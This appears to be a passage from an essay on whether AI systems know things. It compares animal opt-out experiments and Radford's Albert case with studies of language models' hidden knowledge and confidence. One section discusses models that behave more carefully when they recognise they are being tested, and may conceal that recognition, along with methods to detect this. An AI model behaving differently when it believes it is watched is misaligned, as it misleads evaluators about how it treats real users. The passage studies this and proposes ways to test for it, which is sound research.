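The probes can't show conclusively where any particular answer came from. They did noticeably worse when an irrelevant passage contained the right name, and like other probes, they detect a correlation. We could confirm that an answer came from the page by changing "Lee" to "Novak" on the page and asking again. If the chatbot then answers "Novak", its answer depends on the page. If it still answers "Lee", it might be relying on its training, or it might have good reason to distrust the edited page.

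### Moving the mug

An agent that acts in a place where we can move things allows a more direct test. Suppose that a household robot, controlled by a language model with a camera, looks around a kitchen and later has to fetch a mug. Before it looks, we put the mug in either the cupboard or the dishwasher, and we leave a note that may be wrong. Since most of the robot's training text puts mugs in cupboards, it could find the mug by habit, by reading the note or by remembering what it saw:

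| Mug is in | Note says | Habit leads to | Note leads to | Memory leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cupboard | cupboard | cupboard | cupboard | cupboard |
| cupboard | dishwasher | cupboard | dishwasher | cupboard |
| dishwasher | cupboard | cupboard | cupboard | dishwasher |
| dishwasher | dishwasher | cupboard | dishwasher | dishwasher |

If a robot fetches the mug from the cupboard when every cue points there, we learn very little about what guided it. If it goes to the right place in all four cases, its behaviour depends on where it saw the mug. We could then move the mug after the robot has looked, as biologists move ants, to find out whether it checks again on the way. We could also ask for a glass, to see whether it can use what it saw for more than one purpose.

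In one respect, the test works better on a machine than on a jay or a dog. A jay remembers the last trial, and no two jays are quite alike. But an experimenter can save the robot's software before it enters the kitchen and start every trial from the same state, changing only where the mug is. A hundred trials with the mug in each place would give a good estimate of how often the robot goes to the dishwasher when the mug is there and how often it goes there when the mug is not. Roush's version of tracking requires these two probabilities.

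## When what a system says and what it does come apart

A household robot might fetch a mug from the dishwasher every time and still answer "in the cupboard" when someone asks where it is. According to the tracking argument, speech is only one way to show knowledge, so it seems that we should go by what the robot does and ignore what it says. That works less well when a system's words are right and its behaviour is wrong, and for a chatbot it isn't clear which of its outputs count as words and which as behaviour.

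### Albert's history quiz

The philosopher Colin Radford described a human case in 1966. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone quizzing Albert on English history asks when Queen Elizabeth died. Albert is sure he doesn't know, but he says 1603, which is right. He gets many other questions right when he thinks he is guessing. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date, because he must have learned it and never forgotten it, but does not believe it, because he doesn't trust his own answer. If so, knowledge does not require belief.

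Evidentialists, who think a justified belief must fit the believer's evidence, reply that Albert doesn't know the date. He doesn't remember studying English history, so he has no evidence that his answer is right. When someone tells him that most of his answers were correct, he can work out that he learned the subject at school, and then he knows the date again. This is a little odd, since the same memory produces the same answer before and after he hears his score.

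Nozick's four conditions also imply that Albert doesn't know, because they require belief. The behavioural version implies that he does know, as Radford argued, because if Elizabeth had died in 1610, Albert's teachers would have taught him that, and he would have said 1610. We could also say that Albert believes she died in 1603 without realising that he believes it.

But not all of Albert's behaviour fits the fact. He would probably refuse to bet on 1603, and would look the date up before putting it in an essay. His answer, "1603", is also something he says, so the conflict is between what he says about Elizabeth and what he says about himself. He is wrong about himself, because he isn't just guessing. Someone can know a fact without knowing that they know it, and Albert's caution may show only that he doesn't know that he knows the date.

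### Letting an animal skip the question

An animal can't say that it is guessing, but an experimenter can let it skip a test. In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton showed rhesus monkeys a picture and, after a delay, tested whether they could pick it out. On some trials, they could skip the test before seeing it and get a less preferred food. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* summarises the results. The monkeys were less accurate after longer delays when they had to take the test. When they had a choice, they skipped some tests after long delays and stayed accurate on the ones they took.

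A monkey's accuracy on the tests it chooses to take matters more than the fact that it opts out of others, because it could simply learn to opt out after long delays. Suppose that after a certain delay, a monkey remembers the picture on 60% of trials and otherwise picks one of four pictures at random. If it has to take every test, it will be right on 60% + 10% = 70% of them. If it skips some tests only because the delay was long, it will still be right on 70% of those it takes. If its choice instead depends on whether it remembers, and it skips exactly the tests for which it has forgotten the picture, it will be right on all the others.

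Foote and Crystal ran a similar experiment on rats. According to Scientific American's *Rat-Think*, the rats had learned to classify noises of 2 to 3.6 seconds as short and noises of 4.4 to 8 seconds as long. A correct answer earned a large reward, a wrong answer nothing, and opting out a small reward. The rats opted out more often when the length was hard to judge, such as at 4.4 seconds. They were also much more accurate on tests they had accepted than on tests they had to take, according to National Geographic's *Rats check their own knowledge before taking a test*. Foote and Crystal concluded in *Metacognition in the Rat* (2007) that rats know when they don't know the answer.

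### Cues for difficulty

A rat could produce much of this pattern by learning to opt out after noises of about four seconds, because those rarely led to a large reward. It would then be responding to the noise rather than to its own uncertainty. Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, raises the same problem for the first experiment of this kind, which tested whether a dolphin could tell a tone of 2,100 Hz from lower ones. The dolphin mostly opted out when the tone was close to 2,100 Hz, but a human listener could have learned to make the same choices from the tones alone.

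Hampton describes two other explanations that do not require an animal to examine its own memory. An animal that doesn't know the answer tends to hesitate, and it could learn to opt out whenever it notices itself hesitating. Or, if the test and the opt-out appear together, the animal may pick the opt-out because no answer has attracted it first. Offering the choice before the test, as Hampton did in 2001, makes both explanations less likely. Testing the animal with new pictures or sounds helps show whether it has just learned which familiar ones are difficult.

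Templer, Brown and Hampton (2018), in *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, showed six monkeys five pictures, one after another, drawn from a set of 6,000. The monkeys then saw two of the five and had to touch the one that had come first. This is harder when the two pictures were close together in the list, but the pictures themselves don't show how close they were. The monkeys declined the test more often when the pictures had been close together, and they were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take.

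The monkeys also took longer to opt out of a test than to accept it, about 1.57 seconds against 1.37. But these times did not depend on how far apart the pictures had been in the list, so the monkeys can't have used their own slowness to identify the harder tests. They also couldn't answer before choosing, because touching a picture did nothing until they had accepted the test. An observer who had watched the list could also have known which tests were hard, but only by remembering the order, as the monkeys had to.

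The monkeys had little to gain by opting out. A correct answer earned two pellets and opting out earned one, so a monkey guessing between two pictures would average one pellet, the same as if it had opted out. The only disadvantage of guessing was a wait in front of a blank screen after a mistake.

Researchers still disagree about the experiments as a whole. Crystal and Foote, who had tested the rats, accepted in *Metacognition in Animals* (2009) that simpler mechanisms were enough to explain the data from existing methods. Smith, Beran and colleagues replied in *Animal Metacognition* (2009) that learned associations explain some of the important results poorly. Hampton (2019) thinks some monkey behavior appears to depend on introspection, and the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports strong evidence that rhesus monkeys can monitor some of their memories.

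An animal that fails an opt-out test may still know the answer. Albert would fail one, since he would skip questions he could have answered correctly. Passing is evidence of a further ability, which matters most to those who think a knower must be sensitive to the risk of error, as Henderson and Horgan do.

### Facts that a model stores but does not state

An AI agent can be in something like Albert's position. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, imagines an agent that examines some software and correctly concludes that attackers could exploit it. A reviewer with an excellent record warns that investigations like this usually go wrong. The warning is mistaken this time, but the agent accepts it. The agent still believes its conclusion but now judges that belief unjustified, which philosophers call epistemic akrasia.

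Agolli distinguishes between the information a system contains, the information it uses to decide which conclusions to keep, and the information that affects its judgments about whether those conclusions are justified. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) mainly study the first. They asked three fairly small language models roughly 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a certain book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each model. They then trained a probe on other questions to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct.

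They measure knowledge by pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one and calculating the proportion of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. With two correct answers and four incorrect ones, there were eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked three of them correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly. A random ordering would rank all eight correctly one time in fifteen, so this example proves little by itself, but the probe did better on average for every model and every type of question. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced the right answer once in 1,000 attempts.

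Some of this hidden knowledge shows in the model's behaviour if we change the question. When the researchers proposed an answer and asked whether it was true, the probability the model gave to "True" was a better guide to whether the answer was correct than the probability that the model would produce that answer unaided. Similarly, people can recognise a name they can't recall. A defender of tracking can count this as knowledge, because the model's response to the proposed answer depends on the fact. Information that only the probe reveals is harder to count as knowledge, because it may not guide anything the model does.

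### Confidence in words and in action

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues adapted the opt-out test for language models. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of each answer it chose. Then they gave it the same questions with the option of not answering. It declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

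The model's first-round probabilities predicted which questions it would decline. One could object, as with the rat, that the model has learned which kinds of question are hard. The researchers therefore measured each question's difficulty by asking it twenty times with the options in different orders, and also accounted for its wording and topic. The model's probability for its own answer had about ten times as much effect on whether it declined as any of these factors.

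They also intervened inside another model, Gemma 3. They took the difference between its internal activity on confident and unconfident trials and added it to its activity on new questions. The model declined 7.0% of questions with the strongest push towards confidence and 66.5% with the strongest push the other way. This is more direct evidence than a correlation. But the researchers chose the confident trials by comparing the probability of the model's best answer with the probability of its declining. The pattern they added was therefore partly a pattern for not declining, which makes the result less surprising.

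A model can also state how confident it is, and these statements may not guide what it does. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose λ points, and declining would earn nothing. A model that is right with probability c can expect c − λ(1 − c) points from answering, so it should answer only if

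c ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

If a wrong answer loses 10 points, a model should be at least 91% confident before answering, and if it loses 100, at least 99%. The models hardly ever declined to answer, whatever the penalty. On a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67%, but with penalties of 10 or more, its decisions to answer or decline were consistent with its stated confidence only about a quarter of the time. Telling models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

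These results may be compatible with those of Kumaran and his co-authors, who also told models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold, such as 70%. The models adjusted to the threshold, although the first version of the instruction barely worked on Gemma and the researchers had to try twenty rewordings. Wang's models had to work out the threshold from the penalty, and a model might be unable to do that even if it has a usable sense of which answers are unreliable.

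Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found a closer link between what models say and what they do. Models answered a question and rated their confidence, and only later learned that they could withhold the answer. When the ratings were in words, models had rated an answer they went on to give above one they withheld more often than they had rated a correct answer above an incorrect one. The difference was 5 to 26 percentage points in every combination of model and question set. A model's "almost certain" is therefore better evidence that it will give the answer when allowed to withhold it than that the answer is true.

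### When the behaviour is worse informed

Agolli uses an invented example to show why an agent might do better to ignore its own verdict that a conclusion is unjustified. In 1,000 cases, a reviewer warns the agent that its reasoning is faulty, and is right in 900. An internal signal is present in 95 of the 100 sound cases and 45 of the 900 faulty ones. The agent gains 1 point for keeping a sound conclusion and loses 1 for keeping a faulty one. It scores 0 if it gives up every conclusion and 100 − 900 = −800 if it keeps them all. If it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it scores 95 − 45 = 50, even if it can't report the signal and says each time that its conclusion is unjustified.

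The reverse can happen too. Another of Agolli's agents concludes that a company paid an invoice twice because two entries share a number, although numbers in this ledger often repeat. It correctly judges that the match is no evidence but keeps the conclusion anyway. From outside, the two agents look alike, since each acts on something it says is unjustified. We can tell which to trust only by checking how often each process is right in cases where they disagree. Agolli accepts that no study has yet shown a real system to be like the first agent.

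### Whether a model knows that it is being tested

Unlike a monkey that loses food when it makes a mistake, Wang's models lost nothing, and their questions came from well-known tests. If a model recognised this, it had no obvious reason to hold back, and its behaviour would be weak evidence of what it does when mistakes matter.

Asking a model whether it is being tested doesn't settle whether it knows, because the question itself suggests a test, and a model that always says yes will be right in every experiment. We would also have to ask during ordinary use and see whether the answer changes.

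We could also compare what the model does in tests with what it does for real users. But tests tend to have neat wording and a single right answer, and the model may be responding to these features rather than to being tested. To find out which, we could rewrite some real requests to look like tests and some tests to look like real requests. If the model is more careful whenever the wording is neat, it is responding to how the request looks. If a test is an exact copy of a real request and there is no other sign that it is a test, no model could tell the difference.

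Suppose a model denies that it is being tested but is consistently more careful in tests. It might recognise tests but be unable or unwilling to say so. Or training might have rewarded careful answers to requests with certain features common in tests, so that the model takes more care without recognising the test. To distinguish these explanations, we could look for other behaviour that would make sense only in a test, such as treating the people named in the request as invented.

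### Questions and tasks

When Fido digs, it is clear that he is acting and not reporting. Everything a plain chatbot does is produce text, so we can't separate its reports from its actions by looking at the output. We can separate them by how the request is related to a particular proposition p:

- A response is a report on p if the request asks whether p is true.
- A response is a task that depends on p if the request does not ask about p, but which response is correct depends on whether p is true.

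The same response can be a report on one fact and a task that depends on another. Suppose an AI agent has a file of deliveries dated 03/04, 07/04, 12/04, 04/05 and 25/04. The last date shows that the day comes first, since there is no twenty-fifth month. If we ask the agent how many deliveries came in April, the answer "four" is a report on the number of deliveries and also a task that depends on the date format. In a second file, the last date is 04/25 and the others are the same, so the month comes first and only two deliveries came in April.

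| Last date | Correct count | Count if the agent always reads the day first | Count if it always reads the month first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25/04 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 04/25 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

If we assume that an agent leaves out dates it can't read, one that answers "four" for the first file and "two" for the second is sensitive to the format. We can then ask a fresh copy of the agent whether the day or the month comes first. The copy has to be fresh because an agent that has just answered this question may use its answer in the task.

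Suppose the copies count correctly but say "the month" for both files. The correct counts alone don't show that the agent knows the format and merely fails to report it, because the wrong answer is behaviour too, and the state that guides the counting evidently doesn't guide that answer. More tasks would help. If the agent also sorts the deliveries correctly and finds the late ones, the direct answer looks like an isolated failure, as Albert's "I'm guessing" does. If it gets only the April count right, it may just have a way of counting. A task doesn't automatically count for more than a report, because what matters is how much of the agent's behaviour, including its direct answers, depends on the fact.

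### What a report can add

Someone who values verbal reports can accept all this and still point out that success doesn't show how the agent understands the fact. The agent might think the file came from a European company, have noticed that 25 can't be a month, or have matched the file to a similar one. These would lead to different results for a European company's file in which no number is above 12. We could test more files to find out which explanation is right, but asking the agent why it read the dates as it did is quicker.

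An AI system's explanation of its answer might be wrong, so we should treat it as a prediction to test. If the explanation is that the system relied on 25/04, we can remove that row and see whether its confidence in the date format drops. With Fido we have to guess what to change, and there may be no sentence that fits how he thinks of his bone's location.

A report can also be useful even when it shouldn't overrule the behaviour. Agolli extends the example of the 1,000 warnings so that the agent judges its own reasoning using some evidence that the internal signal lacks. Of the 140 conclusions the agent keeps, it judges 39 justified, of which 1 is faulty, and 101 unjustified, of which 44 are faulty. Giving up all 101 would discard 57 sound conclusions, but anyone with time to check only some of the agent's work should start with the 101.
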